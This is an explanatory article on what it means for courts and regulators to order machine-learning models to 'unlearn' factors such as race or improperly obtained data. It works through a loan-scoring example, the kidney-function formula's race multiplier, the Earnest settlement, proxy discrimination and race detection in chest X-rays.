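# Court-ordered unlearning of learned behaviour in machine-learning systems

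## What would it mean to order a trained model to unlearn a factor?

Court-ordered unlearning is a legal remedy in which a court or regulator directs a company to make a trained model stop relying on some factor, such as an applicant's race or a competitor's records. Courts have long ordered people and companies to stop doing things, but a company may not know how to make a machine-learning system stop, because nobody wrote the behaviour into it.

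Two legal scholars at Stanford, Lemley and Casey (2019), in *Remedies for Robots*, describe the problem under the heading "What do you mean you can't?!". Their example is a program that predicts, for a parole board, which prisoners will offend again. A court orders the designer not to take race into account. If programmers wrote a function that uses race, the designer can delete it. If the program worked out from past cases that race predicts reoffending, there may be no such function to delete. Making a system "unlearn" something is then "much less straightforward", and they go further: "Depending on how the robot learns, it might not even be possible." (They use "robot" for software as well as for machines with bodies.)

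Lemley and Casey suggest that once someone has translated a court's order into code, compliance ought to be more certain than it ever is with people, because software does what its code specifies. But a court can only command a person or company, and the owner of a system often has neither the skill nor the legal right to alter what a vendor supplied. The most a court can do then may be to make the owner ask the vendor for a change, or take the system out of use until the change arrives. If the developer is in court, it still has to find what the system learned. Anyone can read a transparent program and see whether race is on its list of factors. It is far harder to work out whether a system has learned that race matters when its code never mentions race and keeps changing as new data come in.

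They cite no technical work for the claim that unlearning may be impossible, and they do not say what "unlearn" would require. The second omission matters a good deal, as a small example shows.

### A loan-scoring model

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers fitted to data rather than on instructions someone wrote. These numbers are called parameters, or weights, and the process of fitting them is called training.

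Imagine a lender with records of 10,000 past loans. Each record gives the borrower's income, debts and race, the share of borrowers in the same postcode who defaulted, and whether this borrower repaid. The lender copied 2,000 of the records from a competitor without permission. An engineer decides on the form of the calculation: multiply each item by a weight and add up the results. The engineer does not choose the weights. A training program starts with arbitrary ones, scores the past borrowers, compares the scores with who actually repaid, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this until the error stops shrinking. Suppose it ends with:

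score = 600 + 2 × income − 3 × debt − 4 × postcode default rate − 30 × race

Income and debt are in thousands of dollars, the postcode default rate is in per cent, and race is 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a white one. The lender approves anyone who scores 640 or more. Suppose two applicants each earn $60,000, owe $10,000 and live in a postcode with a 10% default rate. The white applicant scores 650 and gets the loan, while the Black applicant scores 620 and is refused.

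The training program set the 30-point deduction without anyone at the lender choosing it. Black borrowers in the old records defaulted more often than their incomes, debts and postcodes would predict, perhaps because the lender used to charge them higher interest. An engineer can see the deduction in a formula this short, but a large model can have billions of weights, and usually no single weight represents race.

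### Four things the order might mean

A judge who tells this lender to stop relying on race, or on the competitor's records, could have any of these in mind:

- **Stop using an input.** The lender takes race out of the formula.
- **Remove the influence of certain training data.** The lender turns the model into what it would have been without the 2,000 copied records.
- **Remove a learned association**, meaning a statistical link that the model acquired in training. The score no longer marks people down for being Black, by whatever route.
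- **Stop producing certain outputs or results.** The lender makes sure, say, that it approves Black and white applicants at similar rates, however the scores come about. With a chatbot, the equivalent is to block certain answers.

Removing a factor from a model's inputs may not remove its effect on the scores. Suppose the engineer deletes the race term and retrains the model, because the first run fitted all the other weights with race in the formula. If the city is segregated, the weight on the postcode's default rate may change from −4 to −7, because the postcode is a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about the forbidden one. Before the change, a Black applicant from a postcode with a 20% default rate scored 70 points below an otherwise identical white applicant from a postcode with a 10% rate, with 40 points due to the postcode and 30 to race. After the change, the gap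 is still 70 points, all due to the postcode, so this applicant is no better off even though the lender has stopped using race as an input. The copied records also still influence every weight.

Now suppose the order concerns the copied records. The lender deletes them and trains a new model on its own 8,000 records. If those show the same pattern of defaults, the weight on race will again be about −30, and the lender will still refuse the same Black applicant after complying fully with the order.

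To remove the association itself, the engineers look for weights that penalise nobody for being Black, whether directly or through the postcode. They will usually need to know which past borrowers were Black, so they keep using race data during training, which an order about inputs might forbid. The copied records still influence the other weights. If Black applicants earn less on average, the lender will still refuse them more often.

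The lender could also leave the model unchanged and add points to every Black applicant's score afterwards until the approval rates match. The law may or may not allow this. The formula would still contain the −30, decisions would still use race, and the copied records would still influence the scores.

Real orders mix these meanings. In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts settled with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), Earnest will stop using the "Cohort Default Rate", the average rate of loan defaults at an applicant's college, which allegedly made its model more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants. That is an order about an input, but the settlement itself, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, also requires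 Earnest to "test, monitor, train, retrain, or otherwise modify" its lending models so that they comply with anti-discrimination law, which is closer to an order about results.

The default rate was easy to remove as an input because people had picked the scoring formula's variables and weights by hand, and Earnest had already dropped it in September 2017. A later model poses a harder problem. The attorney general alleged that Earnest designed it, at least in part, to replicate the company's earlier lending decisions. If those included decisions from the years when the default rate counted, the later model could have learned the rate's effect without ever having it as an input. Earnest denied the allegations.

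### Researchers blur the same meanings

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that papers on large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, now use "machine unlearning" for several different goals, and that the term should cover only one of them. They count unlearning as successful if the resulting model is indistinguishable, or nearly indistinguishable, from one trained from scratch on D without F, where D is the full training data and F is the part to be forgotten. For the lender, D is the 10,000 loan records and F is the 2,000 copied ones.

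Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data can give slightly different models, and the definition therefore compares probabilities. In one common version, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in S] + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, this is exact unlearning. Small positive values allow approximate unlearning, a cheaper adjustment that is meant to come close. Yoon and colleagues accept other ways of measuring the distance, as long as the comparison is always with retraining.

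Many methods called unlearning do not compare the altered model with a retrained one. Some lower the probability that a model gives a particular answer. Others scramble its internal signals so that its answers on a topic become unreliable, overwrite one fact with another, or train it to reply that it does not know. Filters placed around a model leave its parameters unchanged. Yoon and colleagues accept that these methods can be useful, but argue that they control outputs and should go by other names. The same confusion affects benchmarks. WMDP counts a model as improved when it gets more questions wrong about biological, chemical and cyber threats, without reference to any particular set of training records. TOFU does compare the altered model with a retrained one, but several later papers used TOFU without that comparison.

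One case in the paper resembles a dispute over a competitor's data. A developer trains its model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model, and later has to make its model unlearn it. If the test consists of the questions in the copied set, a model can pass by refusing to answer them, and it may still keep all the general mathematical skill it gained from the copying. The retraining standard requires removing that skill too, except for whatever a model trained without the copied material would have had.

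Yoon and colleagues concede that blocking answers is often enough when the only worry is that users will see something they should not. More importantly for a court, they also concede that a properly retrained model may still give the "forgotten" answer, because the same information appears elsewhere in the data. The lender that retrained without the copied records met the field's strictest definition of unlearning but still took 30 points off Black applicants. That definition suits an order about data that a company had no right to use, but it fits an order about race badly, because the lender could not remove race by removing any particular set of loan records.

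*Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) defines unlearning more broadly. It includes any technique that changes a model's parameters, but not output filters, and the thing forgotten can be a set of records, a feature that many records share, or a concept. The paper identifies six tasks under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, that unlearning might help with: improving accuracy, reducing bias, protecting confidential training data, undoing the effects of data planted by an attacker, curbing other harmful outputs, and complying with copyright law.

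They point out that unlearning can address bias only by taking things away. If the loan model misjudges Black applicants because the records contain too few of them, there is nothing to unlearn. They would also measure any reduction in bias by ordinary comparisons between groups, which means judging by results.

Some of the gaps they find are legal. They read the Act's data-quality rules as applying to the dataset, so unlearning in the finished model would not cure a breach. They ask lawmakers or courts to settle whether that reading is right, and whether a company that repairs its dataset must also fix the models it has already trained on that data. They also assume that if a developer trains on works whose owners had opted out, the breach happens at the moment of training and later unlearning does not undo it.

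### Who can give the order

In the United States, the classic instrument is the injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, which a judge can issue after a trial. A company that disobeys can be held in contempt and fined or otherwise sanctioned. Many cases never reach trial, and the parties may instead agree on a consent decree, a settlement that the court enters as its own order and can enforce in the same way. Consumer-protection agencies and state attorneys general also investigate companies and negotiate terms. The Earnest settlement took another form, an "assurance of discontinuance" filed in a state court, under which the company paid $2.5 million and must report regularly to the attorney general.

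States now play a larger role in addressing discrimination by models. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that cut back federal use of disparate-impact liability, the doctrine covering rules that look neutral but harm one group more than others. The law firm Frost Brown Todd points out in *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* that states and private plaintiffs can still bring such claims.

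European data-protection authorities can act without a trial. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) issued an opinion on AI models at the request of the Irish authority. *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024), by the law firm Fox Rothschild, lists the measures open to an authority when a developer has used personal data unlawfully: a fine, a temporary limit on processing, erasure of some or all of the dataset, and erasure of the model itself. Before ordering a model erased, the authority has to consider whether erasure is proportionate and whether retraining would be enough. It can also order the retraining, according to *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, a summary by the law firm CMS. These measures all concern data that a company should not have used, which is a different case from that of a lender that collected its records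 lawfully and ended up with a biased model.

The AI Act could reach that lender, but it does not yet. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). So far, enforcement covers banned practices, transparency duties and general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can request that a provider of a general-purpose model take measures to comply or to reduce a serious risk, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

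Credit scoring that can lead to someone being refused a loan is high-risk under the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. An amending law in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to CADE's *EU begins enforcing AI Act transparency rules*. From then on, a national authority that finds a loan-scoring model in breach of those rules must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The European Commission's *Article 79* page sets a limit of 15 working days but does not specify how to correct a model that learned the problem from its data.

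## Why is an explicit rule easy to change by order?

When a system uses a forbidden factor because of an explicit rule, a regulator rarely has to explain how to correct it. Someone can search the code or the policy manual for the rule and delete it. An outsider can check the deletion by reading the new version, but would need tests to check that a learned association was gone. The rule also stays deleted until a person puts it back, whereas a model that a company keeps retraining on new data can learn to use the same factor again.

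A formula that American laboratories used for years to estimate kidney function is a good example, partly because correcting it took more work than these advantages suggest.

### The race multiplier in the kidney formula

Kidneys filter a waste product called creatinine out of the blood. Doctors judge how well they work by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size. A healthy adult under 60 normally has a rate above 90. Laboratories usually estimate it from the creatinine in a blood sample, and many used a formula from 2009 known as CKD-EPI, after the research group that developed it (the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration). For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the formula is:

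estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if he is Black

For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6, dividing 3.6 by 0.9 gives 4, and 4^−1.209 is about 0.187. The age term is about 0.700. Multiplying 141 by 0.187 and the age term gives 18.5. If the man is Black, the last term raises the result to 21.4.

In the United States, people on the waiting list for a kidney start gaining waiting time when their GFR falls to 20 or below, or when they begin regular dialysis. A white man with this blood test result would therefore start gaining time, but a Black man of the same age with the same result would not. Waiting time strongly affects who gets the next kidney.

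The adjustment was easy to see. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) presents it as a box to tick for "yes". The multiplier, 1.159, came from data, much as the 30-point deduction did in the loan-scoring example. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* reports that the developers ran a regression, a standard method of fitting a formula to data, with creatinine, age, sex and race as predictors. The adjustment was easy to remove because it ended up as one labelled number in a published formula.

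### Deleting the number and refitting the formula

Some hospitals removed only the race multiplier and gave every patient the result for a non-Black patient. But the developers had estimated all the numbers in the formula together, so the 141, the exponent and the age term were the best fit only with that multiplier included.

In 2021 the developers went back to the same data, from 8,254 people, and fitted the formula again without race. For a man with raised creatinine it became:

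estimated GFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

Every remaining number moved a little, as the other terms took over part of the work that race had done. The 50-year-old man now gets 19.7, whatever his race. The developers also compared the versions with directly measured kidney function in 4,050 other people:

| Version | Result for the Black man | Result for the white man | Median error, Black participants | Median error, other participants |
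|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula | 21.4 | 18.5 | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 formula, multiplier deleted | 18.5 | 18.5 | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 formula, refitted | 19.7 | 19.7 | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Most of these participants had much healthier kidneys than people waiting for a transplant, so the errors may differ near the threshold of 20. Still, neither race-free version is equally accurate for both groups. Deleting the multiplier puts nearly all the error on Black patients, while refitting the formula spreads it across everyone. A formula that also uses a second blood marker, cystatin C, narrows the gap between the groups. An order not to use race permits either version, and choosing between them is a medical question.

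### How the transplant network changed the rule

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for the national waiting list. Transplant hospitals have to follow its policies even though it is not a court, and one of its committees reviews hospitals that do not. Its rules had mostly let hospitals choose their own formula, but a provision on a rare metabolic disease required one that included race.

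The board approved the change on 27 June 2022, and it took effect a month later. The policy notice from OPTN (2022) rewrites the provision on the rare disease and adds one sentence about estimated GFR (eGFR) to the definition of GFR: "Formulae used to calculate an eGFR must not use a race-based variable." To comply, a hospital might have to retrain staff, update its electronic records and get its laboratory to change the calculation. None of this required research into what the formula had learned.

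Each copy of a written rule is easy to delete, but someone has to delete every copy. The order covered only the copies of the formula that hospitals used for transplant purposes. Four years later, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of pharmacy organisations were still urging a nationwide switch to race-free estimates in decisions about medication. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems have adopted the 2021 formula unevenly.

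### Giving back the lost waiting time

Changing the formula did not restore the waiting time that patients had already lost. In December 2022 the board voted unanimously to make hospitals review their waiting lists and backdate the waiting time of Black candidates whom the old calculation had delayed, according to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*. Hospitals had until 3 January 2024 to finish the first review, and they must still assess newly registered candidates.

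*Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)* (Poff, 2022) sets out which candidates can regain waiting time. The hospital needs a record of an eGFR result above 20 that would have been 20 or less without race. A candidate whose result drops from 22 to 19 when race is removed qualifies, but one whose result drops from 14 to 11 does not, because 14 was already below the threshold. The original plan made the review voluntary, but most public feedback favoured making it compulsory.

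A readable formula makes this kind of repair possible because a hospital can recalculate an old blood test result without race. Hospitals often did not need to recalculate, because large laboratories had printed the Black and non-Black results side by side.

Even so, there was no single answer to what would have happened without race, because hospitals could use any race-free formula and the choice could change whether a patient qualified. Suppose the 50-year-old man's creatinine was 3.5 on some earlier date. The 2009 formula gives him 22.2 with the multiplier and 19.1 without it, so he qualifies from that date if the multiplier is dropped. The 2021 formula gives him 20.4, so he does not qualify under it.

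The correction gave 21,119 candidates extra waiting time between January 2023 and June 2025, with a median gain of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years, according to HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026), a report on a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. When the policy began, transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, while the rate for everyone else did not change significantly. The study was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial, so something else could have contributed, but the lack of a similar rise among other candidates makes the policy a likely cause.

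Of the people who received credit, 7,484 had a transplant during the study period, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any credit. Rohan Khazanchi, who led the study, suggested that some candidates had no diagnosis until their kidneys failed, and that some hospitals had more resources than others to search old records.

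Missing records were a problem at the hospital in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*. Of its 274 eligible Black patients, 109 received credit and 104 had no usable laboratory record. Most of the others had left the list, died or already received a transplant. Reconstructing how the formula had affected each patient was much harder for this hospital than changing the formula.

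### Three duties in the Earnest settlement

The July 2025 settlement between the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office and Earnest deals with written rules and learned behaviour in three consecutive paragraphs.

Paragraph 79 bars any current or future model or process at Earnest from using the Cohort Default Rate of an applicant's college or a variable called school rank. The settlement defines "inputs" as features that a model considers and uses, and has a separate term, "weighted inputs", for those that affect the score. The ban covers all inputs, so Earnest cannot keep the default rate in a model by arguing that it doesn't affect anyone's score.

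An investigator can check this by reading the list of inputs. But paragraph 79 does not mention proxies, such as the name of the college, so a model that uses the name could comply and still treat applicants from each college much as before. Earnest's general duty to keep its models within anti-discrimination law might cover that case.

Earnest used "knockout rules", which rejected applicants automatically. Until 30 June 2023, one of them rejected every non-citizen without at least a green card (proof of permanent residence), before the person had submitted a full application and without considering whether they could repay. Paragraph 80 requires Earnest to stop using this written rule "to the extent it is still in use". If Earnest had already dropped it two years earlier, it could comply by not bringing it back.

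Paragraph 81 forbids any model to "replicate" that rule. This is a different kind of duty because it covers how models behave, including models that Earnest has not built yet. Suppose Earnest trains a new model to imitate its lending decisions from before July 2023, in which it refused everyone without a green card. The weights that best reproduce those decisions will produce the same refusals. Leaving immigration status out of the inputs may not help, because a short American credit history could identify many of the same applicants. The model would then refuse them without containing a green-card rule that anyone could find and delete.

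Earnest therefore cannot meet paragraph 81 by deleting something. It has to find out how each model treats applicants without green cards, and check again whenever it changes a model. The old rule turned these people away before they completed an application, so the company probably has few full applications or repayment records from them to test with.

The settlement also does not define "replicate", so it is unclear what counts as replicating the rule. The old rule rejected everyone in the group, so on a narrow reading, a model that approved a handful of them would not replicate it. On a broader reading, a model would breach the paragraph if it refused them far more often than citizens with similar finances. This reading fits the purpose better, but it leaves open how large a difference is too large. A judge could decide, because a state court keeps the power to enforce or modify the settlement.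 The attorney general would first have to notify Earnest, give it ten days to respond, and meet with it.

The record-keeping duties differ in a similar way. For each knockout rule, Earnest must record the features used, the thresholds and the dates of use. Anyone with that record can work out whom the rule rejects. For each model, Earnest must record the training algorithm, the data, the parameters and the dates of use. A reader could follow the parameters of a short scorecard, but would learn very little from those of a large model about who gets refused. Earnest must also run fair-lending tests on both every year. Even a readable rule needs testing, because its wording may not reveal that it harms one group more than another.

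One clause requires Earnest's policies on refusal notices to include methods for ensuring that it uses "interpretable models", meaning models whose reasons a person can follow. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's software sometimes gave no reason for a refusal, and that an employee then had to come up with one "without insight as to why the model declined the application".

### The model that allegedly copied earlier decisions

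Earnest began refinancing student loans in 2015 and offering new ones in 2019. It allegedly built its model for new loans to replicate, "in part or in whole", its earlier decisions on refinancing applicants. This allegation suggests why the attorney general might worry about replication.

Those earlier decisions came from the hand-built scorecard, which included the Cohort Default Rate until 2017, from the knockout rules, and from underwriters. According to the attorney general, underwriters could override the model's recommendations until 2018, with no written policy for making exceptions and no set practice for recording them. An underwriter might, for example, offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm.

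Earnest could delete the default rate from the scorecard, but a model fitted to decisions made using the scorecard would learn from all these influences, and nothing in the data would separate the effect of the default rate from that of an underwriter's hunch. A ban on inputs, such as the one in paragraph 79, would leave the combined effects in place. Earnest denied the allegations, and the settlement makes no finding about what the later model learned.

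## Why does a model keep relying on a factor after it is removed from the inputs?

When the lender in the loan-scoring example stopped using race, the weight on the postcode grew to compensate. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. If a formula leaves out a variable that affects the outcome, the variables correlated with it absorb some of its effect. For the two applicants in the example, the postcode absorbed all of race's effect. Usually the other inputs absorb only part, and a short calculation shows how much.

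### How much of the gap survives

Suppose a borrower's risk of default depends only on whether they belong to group A. Let A be 1 for members and 0 for everyone else:

risk = a + b × A

Here a is the risk for non-members and b is the extra risk for members. X stands for all the other inputs, which we assume help predict default only because they help predict A.

With enough data, a training program that minimises squared error ends up predicting the average outcome among people with the same inputs. If it cannot see A, it averages over everyone who shares the same X:

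prediction = a + b × p(X)

where p(X) is the proportion of people with inputs X who belong to group A. In effect, the model uses its best guess at each person's group in place of the group itself.

The gap between the groups is now b times the difference between the average p(X) of members and the average p(X) of non-members. Because A is either 0 or 1, that difference equals the covariance of p(X) and A (how closely they vary together) divided by the variance of A (how widely it varies). And because p(X) is the average of A among people with the same X, its covariance with A is simply its own variance. So:

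share of the gap that survives = variance of p(X) ÷ variance of A

This ratio is the R-squared of A predicted from X. It is 0 if the other inputs reveal nothing about group membership and 1 if they reveal it perfectly.

For example, say the risk is 15% for members of group A, who are half the population, and 10% for everyone else. The Northside neighbourhood is home to 80% of group A but only 20% of everyone else. A model given group membership as an input predicts 15% for members and 10% for non-members. If membership is removed, the model can use only the neighbourhood. Northside's residents are 80% group A, so it predicts 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 14% for them. Elsewhere, 20% of residents are in group A, so it predicts 11%.

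Members of group A now average 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 11 = 13.4%, and the others average 11.6%. The gap has fallen from 5 points to 1.8, which is 36% of the original. The formula gives the same answer. Since p(X) is either 0.8 or 0.2, its variance is 0.09. The variance of A is 0.25, and 0.09 ÷ 0.25 = 0.36.

The change helps members of group A who live outside Northside, whose scores fall from 15% to 11%, and hurts non-members in Northside, whose scores rise from 10% to 14% because of who their neighbours are. The effect on decisions can also be larger than on scores. If the lender refuses everyone above 12%, it used to refuse all of group A and nobody else. It now refuses 80% of group A and 20% of the others, so 60% of the gap in refusals remains.

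An input like the neighbourhood may also affect risk independently of the removed factor. The refitted weight then combines that effect with the proxy effect, and an engineer cannot separate the two by reading the weight alone.

### Why more inputs bring back more of the gap

An extra input can only improve the best guess at someone's group or leave it unchanged. Suppose the lender adds more inputs that each split the groups 80 to 20, as the neighbourhood does, and that are unrelated to one another within each group:

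| Number of such inputs | Share of the gap that survives | Remaining gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 53% | 2.6 |
| 3 | 66% | 3.3 |
| 5 | 81% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 95% | 4.7 |

Real inputs overlap, so the share would normally rise more slowly than this. But a large model may have thousands of inputs, none of which needs to look like a stand-in for race.

Deleting the obvious proxies along with the forbidden factor doesn't solve the problem, because a model can still use less obvious ones. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, give the example of an insurer that is barred from using genetic test results. If it also drops family history, its model can still pick up some of the same information from customers' television viewing, spending and location. They expect models to find better proxies as companies supply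 more data.

### Reading race from X-rays

Proxies are hard to remove from medical images because the inputs are tens of thousands of pixels, and no single pixel means anything by itself. Radiologists generally believed they could not tell a patient's race from an X-ray, and many assumed race was irrelevant to reading one.

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) tested whether neural networks could identify a patient's race from medical images. They used about 680,000 chest X-rays of some 209,000 patients, drawn from three collections, along with CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of hands and necks. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or white for chest X-rays), then tested them on new patients, including some from other hospitals.

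The AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how accurately the networks identified a patient's race. For Black patients, it is the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher "Black" score than a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect network gives 1. The networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays, even at hospitals whose images they had not trained on. On mammograms, the AUC was 0.81.

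The team then looked for a simple explanation. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Black patients tend to have denser bones, which look brighter on an X-ray, but the AUC was still about 0.95 after the team removed the brightest parts of the images.

Damaging the images did not remove the information either:

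- At a resolution of 160 × 160 pixels, the AUC stayed above 0.95. Even at 4 × 4 pixels the networks did better than chance.
- Adding noise lowered it to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring to between 0.64 and 0.72.
- One ninth of an image was usually enough to predict race almost as well as the whole.
- A filter that kept only fine texture left images that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays, and the networks could still predict race from them.

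Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate the features that indicate a patient's race in medical images, so they conclude that it may be impossible to make an imaging model "colorblind" by removing those features. They recommend testing models for racial bias and designing them to produce equal outcomes.

Later researchers have found some of the cues to race in X-rays. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reviews work showing that a count of the pixels in each shade of grey is enough to predict race, and that technical settings such as the angle of the X-ray contribute a lot. *RadDiff* (2026), which compares sets of X-rays and describes the differences in words, also attributes race prediction mainly to non-biological factors. Networks predicted race less accurately from heart ultrasound and did not generalize well between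 institutions. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* concludes that those networks were picking up other characteristics that differ between racial groups in the data.

If the cues to race come from how hospitals take X-rays, standardising the procedure could remove some of them. Sutariya and Petersen cropped each image to a box around the lungs before training a diagnostic model, then tested how well a second model could predict race from the first model's internal signals. On images from another hospital, cropping reduced the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 and barely affected diagnosis. On images from the original hospital, it made no difference. Blacking out everything outside the lungs reduced the AUC on the other hospital's images to 0.57, but also made diagnosis there noticeably worse.

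### Do diagnostic models use race?

Gichoya and colleagues mostly trained their networks to predict race, which nobody would do in a clinic. A model trained for another purpose may also retain the information. *Reading Race* (2021), a preprint of the same study, reports that race could be predicted from a network trained to recognise individual patients, with an AUC between 0.83 and 0.90. But a model may retain information about race without using it to make a diagnosis, and an order not to rely on race applies to its use.

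Some models do seem to use information about a factor that is not among their inputs. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* describes an experiment in which researchers trained many versions of a model that detects enlarged hearts, making race easier or harder to predict from the model's internal signals. The difference in error rates between Black and white patients depended strongly on how much information about race a version carried. Because the researchers changed that information themselves, this is better evidence that the model used it than a correlation would be. Some of the fairer versions diagnosed as well as the original.

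In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern across a much larger set of models. For fluid around the lungs, models that carried more information about race also had larger racial gaps in missed diagnoses (a correlation of 0.71). Training methods meant to stop models from relying on such information narrowed the gaps at the original hospital, but a model that was fairer there was often no fairer elsewhere. In 5 of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic tested, models that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair on outside data.

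The best counterevidence comes from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. Using 230,697 X-rays, they subtracted the part of each model's internal signals that a linear formula could predict from a patient characteristic, then measured how much worse diagnosis became. Race was easy to predict from these signals (AUC 0.83), but subtracting it lowered the AUC for diagnosis by only 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to predict (AUC 0.77), yet subtracting it lowered the AUC for diagnosis by 0.018, twelve times as much.

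The omitted-variable formula helps explain this. A proxy can carry no more of an effect than the forbidden factor itself has. If race adds little to the prediction of a disease once the model has accounted for the lungs, b is close to zero, and it matters little how well X predicts race. Kim and colleagues found that models depended most on characteristics with a strong statistical link to the condition the models were diagnosing. The strength of that link alone accounted for about half the variation in dependence.

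The study's test removed only the information about race that a linear formula could find. A more flexible model could still predict race from what was left, with an AUC of 0.91. This limit matters for a court because the study cannot rule out that a diagnostic model uses race in some more complicated way.

A model can also treat racial groups differently without being worse at diagnosing any of them. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, compared 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. Within each hospital, no model differed significantly between racial groups in how well it ranked patients with a condition above patients without it. But each model used the same cut-off score for everyone, and some groups tended to score higher. At one hospital, false-alarm rates differed significantly between groups for 107 of the 117 models,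 typically by 12 per 100 healthy X-rays. At the other, they differed significantly for 54 models, typically by 6 per 100.

They suggest that hospitals look at the cut-off for each group before retraining a model. They did not test a correction. An order not to use race might forbid separate cut-offs, just as it might forbid adding points to Black applicants' loan scores.

### Which proxies are legitimate?

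Almost every useful input is correlated with race to some degree, so an order that banned every such input would leave little to predict with. Lemley and Casey use two examples from parole to distinguish real causes from proxies for race. If members of a minority group reoffend more often because they are poorer on average, a model that considers family poverty is using the real cause, and Lemley and Casey think this may solve the problem of race discrimination. If the model instead uses the street where someone grew up in a segregated neighbourhood, it is using a proxy for race. They add that whether society wants to punish poor people more is a separate matter.

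Prince and Schwarcz offer a statistical version of this distinction. They define proxy discrimination as the use of a seemingly neutral input that is valuable to the company at least partly because it is linked to a protected group. One can test for this by adding the protected characteristic to the model and checking whether the input still predicts the outcome as well as before.

In their example, a life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which raise the risk of some cancers. If the model had applicants' genetic data, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so membership is a proxy for genes. If the model had data on race instead, membership would probably predict claims just as well, so it is not a proxy for race, even though the higher price falls mostly on Black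 applicants.

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a way to remove proxy effects that loses less accuracy than banning the disputed inputs. As Prince and Schwarcz describe it, the company first fits the model with the protected characteristic included, so that the other inputs don't act as proxies for it. When the company scores people, it gives everyone the population average for that characteristic.

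Suppose that living in Northside also adds 2 points of risk for everyone because a large employer has closed. A model without group A as an input predicts 16% in Northside and 11% elsewhere. Of the 5-point difference, 3 points come from the neighbourhood's link to group A and 2 from the closure. A model fitted with group A as an input gives Northside a weight of exactly 2 points. Setting A to the average of 0.5 for everyone then produces scores of 14.5% in Northside and 12.5% elsewhere. Group A still scores 1.2 points higher on average because more of its members live in Northside, but that gap now comes entirely from the closure.

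As in the loan example, the repair needs data on race. Prince and Schwarcz worry that a company that learned how well race predicts its costs might be tempted to discriminate on purpose. They also expect that a law requiring the method could face a constitutional challenge, because it would make companies process data on people's race. The method is also much harder to carry out in a complex model than in a formula with a few weights.

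The repair also depends on which inputs the company has. Prince and Schwarcz distinguish three situations:

- **Causal.** The protected characteristic itself causes the outcome. The gene for Huntington's disease is an example, and a model that cannot see it will look for substitutes such as visits to a support group's website. More data makes the substitutes better.
- **Opaque.** The characteristic stands in for something that nobody can yet measure well. Young women have fewer car accidents than young men partly because they drive more carefully. If insurers can record sudden braking, a model may no longer need a proxy for sex.
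- **Indirect.** The characteristic stands in for something measurable that the company left out. If a job requires height and the model has no data on height, it may guess applicants' sex from what they watch on Netflix. Adding height as an input fixes this.

More data makes the forbidden factor easier for a model to infer, but if the data includes the real cause of the outcome, the factor also adds less to the model's predictions. A court that ordered a company to minimize its inputs could therefore make the opaque and indirect cases worse.

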